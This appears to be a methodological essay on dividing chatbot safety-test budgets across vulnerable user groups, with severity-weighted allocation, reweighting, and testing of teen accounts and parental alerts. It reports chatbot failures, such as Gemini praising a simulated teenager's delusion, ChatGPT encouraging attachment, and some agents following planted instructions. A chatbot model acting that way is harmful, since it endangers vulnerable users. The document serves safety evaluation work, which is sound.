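Multiplying by weights assumes that enough mild harms can outweigh a grave one. Suppose one fault leaves five million users slightly worse off and another contributes to 100 deaths. If a mild harm has a weight of 1 and a death a weight of 10,000, the mild harms total five million and the deaths one million, so by this method the evaluator should put more effort into the mild fault. Many people would find that unacceptable because they believe no number of mild harms can outweigh a death.

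Refusing to accept any added risk of death in exchange for preventing milder harms also creates problems. An evaluator who did this would spend the entire budget on ever less likely ways for a chatbot to contribute to a death, and never test for anything else. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive to a restaurant. Harms that seem mild may also be misclassified, since a user who depends slightly more on a chatbot after each conversation may have lost most of their friends after a year.

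EU practice only partly settles how to weigh severity against frequency. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, a faulty socket cover gives a child second-degree burns three times as often as it causes a fatal shock, but the burns are rated a low risk and the death a serious one. When a product has several risks, the authorities use the highest one instead of adding them up, partly because a total would grow with every scenario an assessor thought of. But the Commission says that a less serious risk may need quick action if very many people use the product, and that an extremely unlikely fatal accident may need action too.

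The choice of weights is partly a question of values, so expertise alone cannot settle who should make it. Clinicians know better than most people what tends to follow a manic episode, but they are not trained to judge how many lost friendships are as bad as one hospital stay. People who have lived through such harms know what they are like, but those who suffered the worst of them may be unable to take part. A developer that chooses its own weights may favour the groups its chatbot already handles well. Chatbot testing has no arrangement like the one in pesticide law, where a legislature sets the default, an agency must justify departures from it, and courts can check the justification.

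Without one, evaluators can at least fix the weights before seeing the results, publish them with their reasons, and report each group's unweighted failure rate. When two chatbots are close, they can also publish the weight at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own judgment. Suppose again that 1% of users are in crisis. One chatbot fails 1% of them and 2% of everyone else, while another fails 2% of them and 0.2% of everyone else. The second chatbot does less total harm if failing a person in crisis is less than about 178 times as bad as failing anyone else, and the first does less if it is worse than that.

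## Dividing the test budget between groups

A group's risk is its prevalence times its failure rate times its severity weight, but its share of the test conversations need not match its share of the risk. Some failure rates take more conversations to measure than others, and an evaluator searching for failures needs a different split from one estimating total harm. The rule for dividing a sample to make an estimate dates from the 1930s and needs only a small change to account for severity.

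### The rule for estimating total harm

Let W be a group's prevalence, s its severity weight, p its failure rate and n the number of test conversations it gets. After the test, the evaluator estimates the average harm per conversation by adding up W × s × (observed failure rate) over all groups. The unit of harm is one failure with an ordinary user.

Chance makes the observed failure rates differ from the true ones. Statisticians measure this error by its variance, the average squared distance from the true value. For a failure rate observed in n independent conversations, the variance is p(1−p) ÷ n. Multiplying the rate by W × s multiplies its variance by (W × s)², and the variances of separately tested groups add up:

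variance of the harm estimate = sum over groups of (W × s)² × p(1−p) ÷ n

The evaluator needs the values of n that add up to the budget and make this sum as small as possible. One way to find them is to assign conversations one at a time. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (*TS-Neyman*, 2026) show that when a group has n conversations, one more shrinks its term by the term's numerator divided by n(n+1). Always giving the next conversation to the group with the largest reduction produces the best division at every budget. Their formula has no severity weights, but adding a weight has the same effect as making the group larger.

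Under the best division, the reduction is about the same in every group, because otherwise moving a conversation from one group to another would help. Since n(n+1) is close to n², W × s × √(p(1−p)) ÷ n must also be about the same in every group. Therefore:

n is proportional to W × s × √(p(1−p))

The last factor is the standard deviation, which measures how much outcomes vary between single conversations. It is zero if the chatbot always or never fails, and largest if it fails half the time. At low failure rates it is close to √p, where p is the failure rate, so a group with four times the failure rate of another gets about twice as many conversations if the other factors are equal.

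Setting every weight to 1 gives Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. This allocation minimises the error in the estimate of the chatbot's overall failure rate.

### An example with 10,000 conversations

The prevalence figures in this example are OpenAI's weekly shares of users. The calculation treats them as shares of conversations and ignores overlaps between groups. The failure rates and severity weights are invented.

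| Group | Prevalence | Failure rate (invented) | Severity weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10% | 100 |
| Suicidal planning | 0.15% | 5% | 200 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 8% | 20 |
| Everyone else | 99.63% | 0.5% | 1 |

For suicidal planning, W × s × √(p(1−p)) is 0.0015 × 200 × 0.218, or about 0.065. The values for all four groups add up to 0.165, so the suicidal planning group gets 39.7% of the budget. The table compares this division with proportional and Neyman allocation. The Neyman column is one conversation short because of rounding.

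| Group | Proportional | Neyman | Severity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 7 | 29 | 1,274 |
| Suicidal planning | 15 | 46 | 3,968 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 15 | 57 | 494 |
| Everyone else | 9,963 | 9,867 | 4,264 |

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) recommends proportional allocation for testing AI products, meaning that each group is sampled at its real share, and argues that this adequately represents even small but critical groups. Proportional allocation does guarantee that such groups appear in the sample, but seven conversations with people in psychosis or mania provide very little information about the chatbot's failure rate.

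Neyman allocation gives the three vulnerable groups three to four times as many conversations as proportional allocation, but still fewer than 60 each. This split is right for estimating the overall failure rate. With these figures that rate is 0.52%, and 95% of failures involve users outside the vulnerable groups, so those groups barely affect it. Neyman allocation reduces the error in the estimated rate by only about 1% compared with proportional allocation.

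When the goal is to estimate harm weighted by severity, 57% of the conversations go to 0.37% of the users. The true harm in this example is equivalent to 294 ordinary failures per 10,000 conversations. Dividing the conversations this way gives an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 16, compared with 188 under proportional allocation. An evaluator using proportional allocation would need 1.3 million conversations to match the standard error of 16.

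However, the severity-weighted division makes the error in the plain failure rate about 50% larger than Neyman allocation does, because it tests fewer than half as many ordinary users.

### How much the weights decide

If the evaluator cuts the weight for suicidal planning from 200 to 20, the same rule gives 1,982 conversations to psychosis or mania, 617 to suicidal planning, 768 to attachment and 6,633 to everyone else. The suicidal planning group loses more than 80% of its conversations, although the chatbot and its users haven't changed.

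Weights of 20 and 200 could both be defensible. The European Union's product-safety ratios imply that a death counts about 10,000 times as much as a minor harm. A weight of 200 would then mean that one failure in 50 leads to a death, and a weight of 20 would mean that one in 500 does. No published evidence establishes which rate is closer to the true one.

The other inputs matter too, but the failure rate matters less because of the square root. Changing one figure for the suicidal planning group at a time gives these results:

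| Change | Conversations with the group |
|---|---|
| None | 3,968 |
| Failure rate cut to a tenth | 1,755 |
| Prevalence cut to a tenth | 617 |
| Severity weight cut to a tenth | 617 |

Prevalence has the same effect on the budget as the severity weight, but an evaluator with access to the conversations can improve a prevalence estimate by checking more of them. The severity weight is partly a value judgment, so reading more conversations won't settle it. In practice, the least certain judgment often has the most influence on the budget.

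Setting a rare group's weight too low increases the standard error of the harm estimate more than setting it too high. If the appropriate weight is 200 but the evaluator divides the budget as if it were 20, the standard error is 71% larger than necessary. If the appropriate weight is 20 but the evaluator divides the budget as if it were 200, it is 21% larger. An evaluator unsure which of two weights to use for a rare group should therefore usually plan with the higher one.

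An equal split is a reasonable fallback for testers who cannot justify any particular weights. In this example, giving each group 2,500 conversations makes the standard error of the harm estimate 20% larger than under the best division if the weight for suicidal planning is 200, and 40% larger if it is 20. That is much better than proportional allocation, although it nearly doubles the error in the plain failure rate. An equal split would work less well with 50 groups, because everyone else would get only 200 conversations.

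### When conversations cost different amounts

Test conversations with some groups cost more, usually because an expert has to read them. If c is the cost of one conversation, Morikawa and colleagues give a version of the rule that divides each group's share by the square root of its cost:

n is proportional to W × s × √(p(1−p)) ÷ √c

Suppose a conversation costs one unit when only a judge model scores it and 25 units when a clinician also reads it, and that clinicians read every conversation with the three vulnerable groups. A budget of 10,000 units then pays for 77 conversations with people in psychosis or mania, 241 about suicidal planning, 30 about attachment and 1,294 with everyone else. The 348 conversations that clinicians read use 87% of the budget.

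Thirty conversations about attachment can't support much of a conclusion. It is usually better to have the judge model score every conversation and clinicians check a sample. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe how to combine the judge's scores with the human labels. Their method estimates the chatbot's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and uses the human labels to limit how large those errors could plausibly be. The version that estimates the judge's errors separately in each part of the sample had up to about 30% lower squared error than the strongest alternative they tried. They divided the sample by the judge's confidence, but an evaluator could also divide it by user group.

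The clinicians' sample should include ordinary users, because a judge model's false flags can inflate that group's estimated harm. If the model caught 90% of real failures but wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, the estimate would rise from the true figure of 50 ordinary failures per 10,000 conversations to about 144.

### Dividing the budget before the failure rates are known

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the test is meant to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares ways of dividing a human audit, therefore treats allocation based on the true rates as an ideal that no auditor can use.

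A common solution is to work in two steps. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a pilot that tests every question a few times, estimating how much the results vary, and dividing the remaining queries by Neyman's rule. The same procedure works for groups of users if the pilot is large enough. A pilot of 20 conversations can easily contain no failures with a group that the chatbot fails 5% of the time. The estimated failure rate p is then zero, and so is √(p(1−p)), so the rule gives the group no further conversations.

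Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35% and compared how well different rules estimated the overall error rate with between 100 and 2,000 observations. A two-step rule that used the pilot results without adjustment had between 4 and 38 times the squared error of the ideal division, while an equal split had only about 1.4 to 1.5 times. In a test on real online comments, the two-step rule's disadvantage grew from 1.3 times with 100 labels to 16 times with 2,000. Extra budget probably helps little when none of it goes to a group that looked safe in the pilot.

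Morikawa and colleagues' own method assigns observations one at a time. At each step, it uses the evidence so far to draw a plausible amount of variation for every group, then picks the group that would benefit most if those draws were correct. A group with few observations has a wide range of plausible values, so the method can still pick it. In the simulation, the method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Morikawa and colleagues assume that each result arrives before the next choice, which suits simulated users better than a study that recruits people in batches. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also notes that several analyses of such adaptive methods focus on very large budgets, which most chatbot evaluators don't have.

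Starting from a beta prior, as in the earlier pilot calculation, is a simpler protection. With the vague prior Beta(1, 9), a pilot of 20 conversations without a failure gives an estimated failure rate of 3.3% instead of zero. In the worked example, the suicidal planning group would then get 3,514 conversations, compared with the 3,968 it would get if the evaluator knew the true rate of 5%.

Another option is to add a constant to √(p(1−p)). *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.75 when dividing labels between groups of benchmark questions, which are grouped by how uncertain a smaller model is about them. Because √(p(1−p)) is never more than 0.5, no group can get more than about 1.7 times as many labels for its size as another. This rule needed on average 23% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.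 The savings may not carry over to safety testing, because these benchmarks had checkable answers and much higher error rates than a safety tester would expect.

### Floors and a reserve

The rule minimises the error in one total, so it can leave a group with too few conversations for an evaluator to draw conclusions about it. Setting a minimum number of conversations for each group prevents this.

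A common choice is about 300 test conversations, because that many without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes more than 2,995. Of the eight public test suites the paper reviewed, seven were large enough to show a rate below 1%, but none were large enough for 0.1%.

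A floor of 300 conversations supports the claim "below 1%" only if none of them contains a failure. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have a 78% chance of at least one failure in 300 conversations. To tolerate one failure and still claim a rate below 1%, the evaluator needs about 475 conversations. If the failure rates in the worked example were right, 300 conversations with a vulnerable group would contain 15 to 30 failures. The floor would then let the evaluator estimate the failure rate to within about three percentage points either way.

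Repeating the same profiles makes a group's minimum sample less informative, just as it does a pilot. With the correlation estimated from SIM-VAIL, ten conversations with each of 30 profiles give only about as much information as 65 independent conversations, so the minimum should apply to the number of different profiles where possible.

Floors often reduce the precision of the overall estimate only slightly. Under Neyman allocation in the example, raising the three vulnerable groups to 300 conversations each leaves 9,100 for everyone else and increases the error in the overall failure rate by less than 4%. The severity-weighted division already gives every group more than 300, so the floor doesn't change it. With a budget of 3,000, however, that division would give the attachment group only 148 conversations. The evaluator would raise that to 300 and divide the other 2,700 among the remaining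 groups by the same rule, which gives 362 to psychosis or mania, 1,127 to suicidal planning and 1,211 to everyone else.

Floors are harder to meet with many groups or a small budget. Ten groups with a floor of 300 each need 3,000 conversations, more than twice the 1,200 in the earlier example of a modest test. An evaluator with 1,200 has to accept a weaker limit, merge groups, or test only some groups on each version of the chatbot, in rotation. Rotation is risky because a new version can perform worse with a group that the evaluator skipped.

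The evaluator should also set aside part of the budget as an exploration reserve for risky users outside the listed groups. A reserve of 10% is a reasonable starting point, though no published evidence supports a particular figure. In the example, 1,000 conversations would go to the reserve, leaving 1,147 for psychosis or mania, 3,571 for suicidal planning, 444 for attachment and 3,838 for everyone else. The standard error of the harm estimate would grow by about 5%. The reserve's results should stay out of that estimate because the evaluator picks its test users for being unusual.

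### Dividing the budget to find failures

When the aim is to find serious failures, the best next conversation is the one with the highest p × s, the chance of failure multiplied by its severity. In the example, p × s is 10 for psychosis or mania, 10 for suicidal planning, 1.6 for attachment and 0.005 for everyone else. An evaluator who followed this calculation strictly would spend the whole budget on the first two groups.

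Splitting the 10,000 conversations evenly between these two groups would produce about 750 failures. The severity-weighted split for estimating harm would produce nearly 390. Proportional allocation would produce about 52, almost all of them with ordinary users.

An evaluator who doesn't know the failure rates has to learn them while searching for failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested several methods for doing this on airline-booking tasks, not on conversations with vulnerable users. They recorded 824 attempts by an AI agent to complete 70 tasks for a simulated customer, such as changing or cancelling a flight. Both the agent and the customer were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then replayed the attempts in different orders to see how quickly each method found failures.

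Each task had a fixed impact score from 1, for only looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. The rule based on failure rates usually chose the task with the highest observed failure rate, but picked one at random 10% of the time. It treated untested tasks as certain to fail so they would get a first attempt. A second rule multiplied the observed failure rate by the impact score. The table gives the total impact of the failures each approach found in 50 attempts.

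| Way of choosing the next task | Total impact of failures found |
|---|---|
| All tasks equally often | 62 |
| Highest failure rate | 166 |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 205 |
| Best possible | 250 |

A more elaborate method that also predicted failures from task features reached 215. Even the simplest rule found more than two and a half times as much as testing all tasks equally often. Much of the gain came from avoiding the 24 of 70 tasks that never failed. Equal testing used 34% of its attempts on those tasks, compared with 5.5% for the two rules in the table and 2.8% for the elaborate method.

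The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 of the 824 attempts, the two rules found almost every failure, and equal testing found 81% of the possible impact. The advantage shrank partly because the replay had a fixed stock of attempts, whereas an evaluator with simulated users can always generate another conversation.

The gains are likely to be smaller in chatbot safety, where failures may be rarer. The airline agent failed in roughly 22 of the 50 attempts even when tests were divided equally among tasks, so an allocation rule could quickly identify the hard tasks. If a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations with a certain profile, the evaluator needs about 14 conversations for an even chance of seeing at least one failure. A search among hundreds of profiles would use much of a small budget just locating failures. Grouping similar profiles would help, because a failure with one manic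 user is evidence about other manic users.

The total also counted repeated failures of the same task. Fifty failures on one irreversible cancellation would score the maximum of 250, but an engineer might learn only one thing from them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. A chatbot evaluator could give full credit only to the first few failures of each kind, then move on to other profiles.

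They also warn against treating a rarely tested scenario as safe. A search stops testing groups that look harmless, so it produces the least evidence about them. If the impact score is wrong, the rule may also leave important scenarios undertested. Both problems are good reasons to keep the floors when the aim is to find failures.

### Combining coverage and risk

Some evaluators want one sample that covers ordinary use and concentrates on serious risks. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, the Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF), for AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. The evaluator divides the possible situations into regions by features such as task type, interaction length and the severity of a mistake. The evaluator then uses usage logs, incident reports, earlier adversarial tests and expert judgment to estimate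 how often the situations in each region arise in real use and how serious a failure would be.

HAAF then scores a whole set of test scenarios instead of counting conversations per region. A set scores higher if it covers more regions, includes more high-risk situations and combines several pressures in one scenario, and lower if its scenarios repeat each other. Neyman's rule doesn't consider the last two criteria. It would give the suicidal planning group 3,968 conversations whether they covered 3,968 different situations or repeated the same one.

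HAAF is less useful for deciding exactly how many conversations each group should get. Four multipliers control the balance between its criteria, but Qi and colleagues give no values for them and describe the formula as a design principle, not a fixed recipe. They demonstrated the framework with 100 scenarios of their own, at least 14 for each of the five qualities they measured. Because they balanced the sample by design, the demonstration doesn't test whether the framework can reproduce the mix of situations in real use.

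A chatbot evaluator could first use Neyman's rule, with severity weights and floors, to set the number of conversations for each group, then use HAAF's criteria to help choose varied profiles within each group.

### Reweighting the results

Oversampling makes a test's totals misleading until the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the severity-weighted division produce failures at about the expected rates: 127 with people in psychosis or mania, 198 with people planning suicide, 40 with people attached to the chatbot and 21 with everyone else. The total is 386 failures, or 3.9% of the conversations, which is more than seven times the true rate.

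To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by its prevalence and adds up the results:

(0.07% × 127 ÷ 1,274) + (0.15% × 198 ÷ 3,968) + (0.15% × 40 ÷ 494) + (99.63% × 21 ÷ 4,264) = 0.52%

Each test conversation is weighted by how many real ones it represents, so a conversation with an ordinary user counts about 425 times as much as one with a person in psychosis or mania. One more failure among ordinary users would raise the estimated failure rate by 0.023 percentage points, while one more among people in psychosis or mania would hardly change it.

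To estimate harm, the evaluator also multiplies each term by the group's severity weight. The result is equivalent to 293 ordinary failures per 10,000 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 260 to 325. The corrections can be made in any order, but weighting failures by severity without correcting for oversampling would make the estimate about 180 times too high, because severity would count both in choosing the sample and in scoring it.

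An inaccurate prior guess at the failure rates doesn't bias the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that a reweighted estimate is correct on average however the sample is divided, as long as it includes every group and the evaluator samples at random within each one. If the evaluator assumed that the chatbot fails 1% of people in psychosis or mania when the true rate is 10%, that group would get 462 conversations instead of 1,274, but the standard error would be only 7% larger. If the group got no conversations, however, the estimate would miss almost a quarter of the harm, and reweighting couldn't correct the error.

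The proof doesn't cover errors in the prevalence estimate. Using a wrong prevalence to divide the budget only makes the harm estimate less precise, but using it to reweight the results makes the estimate wrong. If suicidal planning were twice as common as OpenAI estimates, the true harm would be 444 instead of 294, and running more test conversations would not reveal the error.

The proof also does not cover a division that depends on the results. If a pilot helps decide how many conversations each group gets and also counts towards the final failure rate, that rate will usually be slightly too low on average, because a group that looks safe by luck gets fewer further conversations that could correct the impression. The bias is small when the pilot is a small part of the group's sample, and the evaluator can remove it by leaving the pilot out of the final figures.

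### Reporting each group separately

Even a correct total can hide what happened to a particular group, so the evaluator should publish the results for every group beside it. For the example, the report could look like this:

| Group | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Harm per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 1,274 | 127 | 10.0% (8.4–11.7%) | 70 |
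| Suicidal planning | 3,968 | 198 | 5.0% (4.4–5.7%) | 150 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 494 | 40 | 8.1% (6.0–10.8%) | 24 |
| Everyone else | 4,264 | 21 | 0.5% (0.3–0.8%) | 49 |

Suppose the next version of the chatbot fails 4% of people planning suicide instead of 5%, but 14.3% of people in psychosis or mania instead of 10%. The first change removes 30 units of harm and the second adds 30, so the total stays the same. A reader who saw only the total would not know that the chatbot had become more dangerous for people in psychosis or mania.

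The separate rates also let readers apply their own weights. Someone who thinks 20 is the right weight for suicidal planning can change that group's harm from 150 to 15 and get a total of 158 without running new conversations. The estimate would be less precise than one from a test designed for that weight, but still valid.

Qi and colleagues found similar differences when they tested AI agents. They gave 13 systems a risk-weighted failure score, which is the severity of the failed scenarios as a share of the severity of all scenarios. Qwen3-32B and GPT-oss-120B had similar scores, 0.46 and 0.48, but their developers would need to fix different things. Qwen3-32B resisted every attempt to mislead it with planted instructions, while GPT-oss-120B resisted 55%. In the safety scenarios, such as requests to disclose confidential data, Qwen3-32B avoided violations only 9% of the time and GPT-oss-120B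 27%. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 scenarios on planted instructions and 22 on safety, but a gap between 100% and 55% is unlikely to be chance.

Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas for each group for the same reason, along with published sample sizes, uncertainty ranges and group measures chosen in advance. Choosing in advance matters because an evaluator who compares enough groups after the test will find one that appears to have improved by chance. With 20 groups and no real change in any of them, testing each group at the usual 95% confidence level gives a 64% chance of at least one apparent change.

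## Choosing test users under 18

A test profile of a minor has to describe the account as well as the person, because the same chatbot can give two fifteen-year-olds in the same distress different protection if one registered with her real age and the other claimed to be 19. The account details include the registered age, whether a parent has linked to the account, and how long the teenager has used it. The evaluator also chooses the child's real age, the conditions to cover and the length of the conversation.

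### Age bands

Some chatbot users are younger than the terms allow. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, but children as young as nine use it. *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, cites a survey in which 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used. Because of the age limit, a test account for a ten-year-old needs a false age.

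Researchers disagree about how much a user's age changes a chatbot's behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) used simulated children at different stages of development in 1,200 conversations, and safety scores were up to 11.5% lower with the youngest than with adolescents. The institute compared ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no difference in any of its tests. Both results could be right if a chatbot responds to how a child writes and what she asks about, but not to the age registered on the account. A test profile for a younger child therefore needs questions and wording typical of that age.

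The same reply can also suit one age and not another. On a matched set of mental-health prompts, the reading level of ChatGPT's replies rose from about eighth grade in the summer to about tenth grade in September, which is a bigger problem for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old. Splitting minors into ages 9 to 12, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17 would capture most of these differences, though no study supports those exact cutoffs.

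### Conditions and conversation length

For Common Sense Media's earlier assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab posed as teenagers with 13 conditions, including anxiety, ADHD, eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They used teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Claude had no teen protections to test, because Anthropic does not allow users under 18.

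The chatbots often replied appropriately to a single, explicit message, especially about suicide or self-harm. They did much worse in long conversations, where they missed warning signs and followed side issues. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a simulated girl, Lakeesha, who told Gemini she had built a tool for predicting the future and that only she received its messages. Gemini called this "a unique and profound ability".

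The assessment does not separate the effects of length and indirectness, because the short tests used clear statements and the long ones let symptoms emerge gradually. Adding long conversations with an explicit disclosure and short ones with only a hint would help show which causes the failures. Meta objected that the tests came before important safety updates, so the results may not reflect how its current chatbot behaves.

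In 2026 the institute tested only ChatGPT, with more than 4,000 prompts on subjects from suicide to homework. It sent about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that responses to 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts should include a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or general medical help.

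After the launch, 74% of the replies to those 201 prompts included such a resource, so ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals. The figure was 77% before the launch, a difference of about six replies that could easily be due to chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, and the change varied widely between conditions.

| Condition | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
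|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood problems | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

An evaluator who covered only suicide and self-harm would have seen a modest decline and missed that hotlines nearly disappeared from replies about depression. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the table cannot show that the teen version caused these changes.

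The failure rate also depends on what counts as a referral. After the launch, 94% of the replies encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, but the institute did not count that as a crisis resource. An evaluator who counted it would find far fewer failures. The stricter standard makes sense for a child who is in danger from their parents, and for some emergencies that cannot wait until a parent comes home.

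Test users with the same condition should differ in how severe their symptoms are. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) describes conversations between four chatbots and simulated teenagers who differed in sex, diagnosis and severity of symptoms. The chatbots' replies covered more of what clinical guidelines recommend for anxiety than for depression, and more for moderate cases than for severe ones. A sample of mostly moderate cases would therefore overstate how well a chatbot responds to the teenagers who need help most.

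A list of diagnoses also leaves out healthy teenagers who become attached to a chatbot. The institute ran 168 prompts about everyday subjects on ChatGPT accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern but told her she did not have to stop. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to an adult when another person posed the risk, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. korabench's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* found a similar weakness, with scores of 27% for attachment and 28% for handling mental health, both among the lowest for any topic.

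Evaluators should also decide how to measure a long conversation. ChatGPT showed the institute's testers only two break reminders, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. It showed none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts split among several chats. Counting only the messages in each chat would make those sessions look like several short conversations.

### Too few conversations per chatbot

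Covering more products leaves fewer conversations for each one. Ryan Brewster and colleagues examined 25 chatbots through 75 conversations, an average of three each, in a research letter in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, summarised in HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025). Fifteen were companion chatbots, built for friendship or romance, and ten were general assistants. According to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*, the researchers posed as teenagers, using medical education cases about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use.

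General assistants and companions both often handled the crises badly, and the companions did worse. All ten general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any procedure for verifying age.

Each chatbot had three conversations, probably one for each kind of crisis. That is enough to compare the 45 conversations with companions to the 30 with assistants, but not to judge any one product, because a chatbot that handled all three conversations well could have a true failure rate as high as 63%. The letter is still a good reason to test minors on companion chatbots.

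### Account history and parental alerts

A parent who links an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a high-risk conversation. To find out what triggers one, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before the conversation began. Testers played four teenagers:

- Amara, 14, who asked for a plan to end her life.
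- Priya, 13, who wanted to cut herself more deeply.
- Vivian, 17, who was restricting her food after a stay in residential treatment.
- Elise, 16, who was purging up to twice a day and hiding it from her family.

The conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour, and testers disclosed the danger explicitly from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

The institute received four alerts on accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, one such account produced two alerts from 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, a separate account produced two alerts from 251 such prompts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on the account's history than on the severity of what the teenager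 says.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson quoted in Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) said "the bulk of their testing" may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the company also said a technical issue may have delayed messages. OpenAI employees review flagged content before the company alerts a parent, which it aims to do within an hour.

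The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, said the conclusion stood because several accounts past the activation period still produced no alerts, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

The strength of that reply depends on how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours. If twelve such accounts produced no alerts, we could say with 95% confidence that ChatGPT alerts parents in at most 22% of similar cases. With only three accounts, the limit would be 63%. Two of the four invented teenagers, Vivian and Elise, also had eating disorders, but OpenAI did not turn on alerts for those until September 10, so their earlier conversations could not have triggered one. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, parents would still get no alert if their daughter disclosed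 a suicide plan soon after they linked the accounts.

The comparison between new and used accounts is also weak evidence about the effect of account history, because the new accounts were free and some had only just been linked, while the account that produced the alerts after the launch was paid. The institute suspects that a teenager with months of homework chats would be no better protected at her first disclosure than someone with a new account. It did not test such an account, although many real teenagers probably have one.

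An evaluator can separate these explanations by testing three kinds of account: new, long used for ordinary subjects, and long used for conversations about distress. All should have the same subscription and a parent link at least a day old. The evaluator must start the accounts with history months before the test. For alerts, the number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts, because hundreds of messages on one account show only how the system treats one child.

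Earlier conversations on an account can also affect the replies. The institute left ChatGPT's memory on and tested many conditions on the same accounts. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the clinicians thought did not need one. The institute treats this as over-referral, but the referrals might have been reasonable if suicide had already come up on the account. Using a separate account for each invented teenager would rule out this explanation.

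A share of the test conversations should also use accounts without parental controls, because alerts and parent-set limits do not protect teenagers whose parents have not linked an account. Common Sense Media says parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. The institute ran its before-and-after comparison of crisis referrals on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, so the 74% may not apply to a 17-year-old without a linked parent.

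The institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and companies whose products it evaluates, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a new California law on chatbots and minors, and the institute says ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements. The institute could be lenient because of its funding or severe because of the campaign for the law, so the published prompts, counts and account settings are a better basis for trust than its independence.

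### Adults playing teenagers

Adults or language models played the minors in all these tests. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* describes in detail how adults can do this consistently. For that study, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025) wrote short descriptions of two young people, a high-school girl with social anxiety and a college student with depression. Each rater opened with a line based on the description and then improvised in character. If the chatbot asked about television, for instance, a rater could name a programme that the character would like.

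This keeps the conversation coherent, which a fixed script cannot do, but it adds differences between raters. Agreement between raters scoring the same pilot conversation was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.81 after they discussed their disagreements and clarified the instructions. The raters used separate accounts and were advised to leave questions about crises until last so that those would not influence other replies.

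Adult raters can be trained to agree and still not sound like teenagers. They may use outdated slang, explain their feelings more clearly than a child would, or mention the important symptom too early. The Brainstorm psychiatrists based their scenarios on patients they had treated, which is better than inventing them, but a teenager may tell a psychiatrist things that she would put very differently, or leave out, when writing to a chatbot. Testing with adults also cannot show whether a teenager would read the chatbot's advice or follow it.

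Research on "youth" may include adults. One of the two characters was a college student, who could well be over 18. An evaluator who uses failure rates from such research should check how many of the test users were minors.

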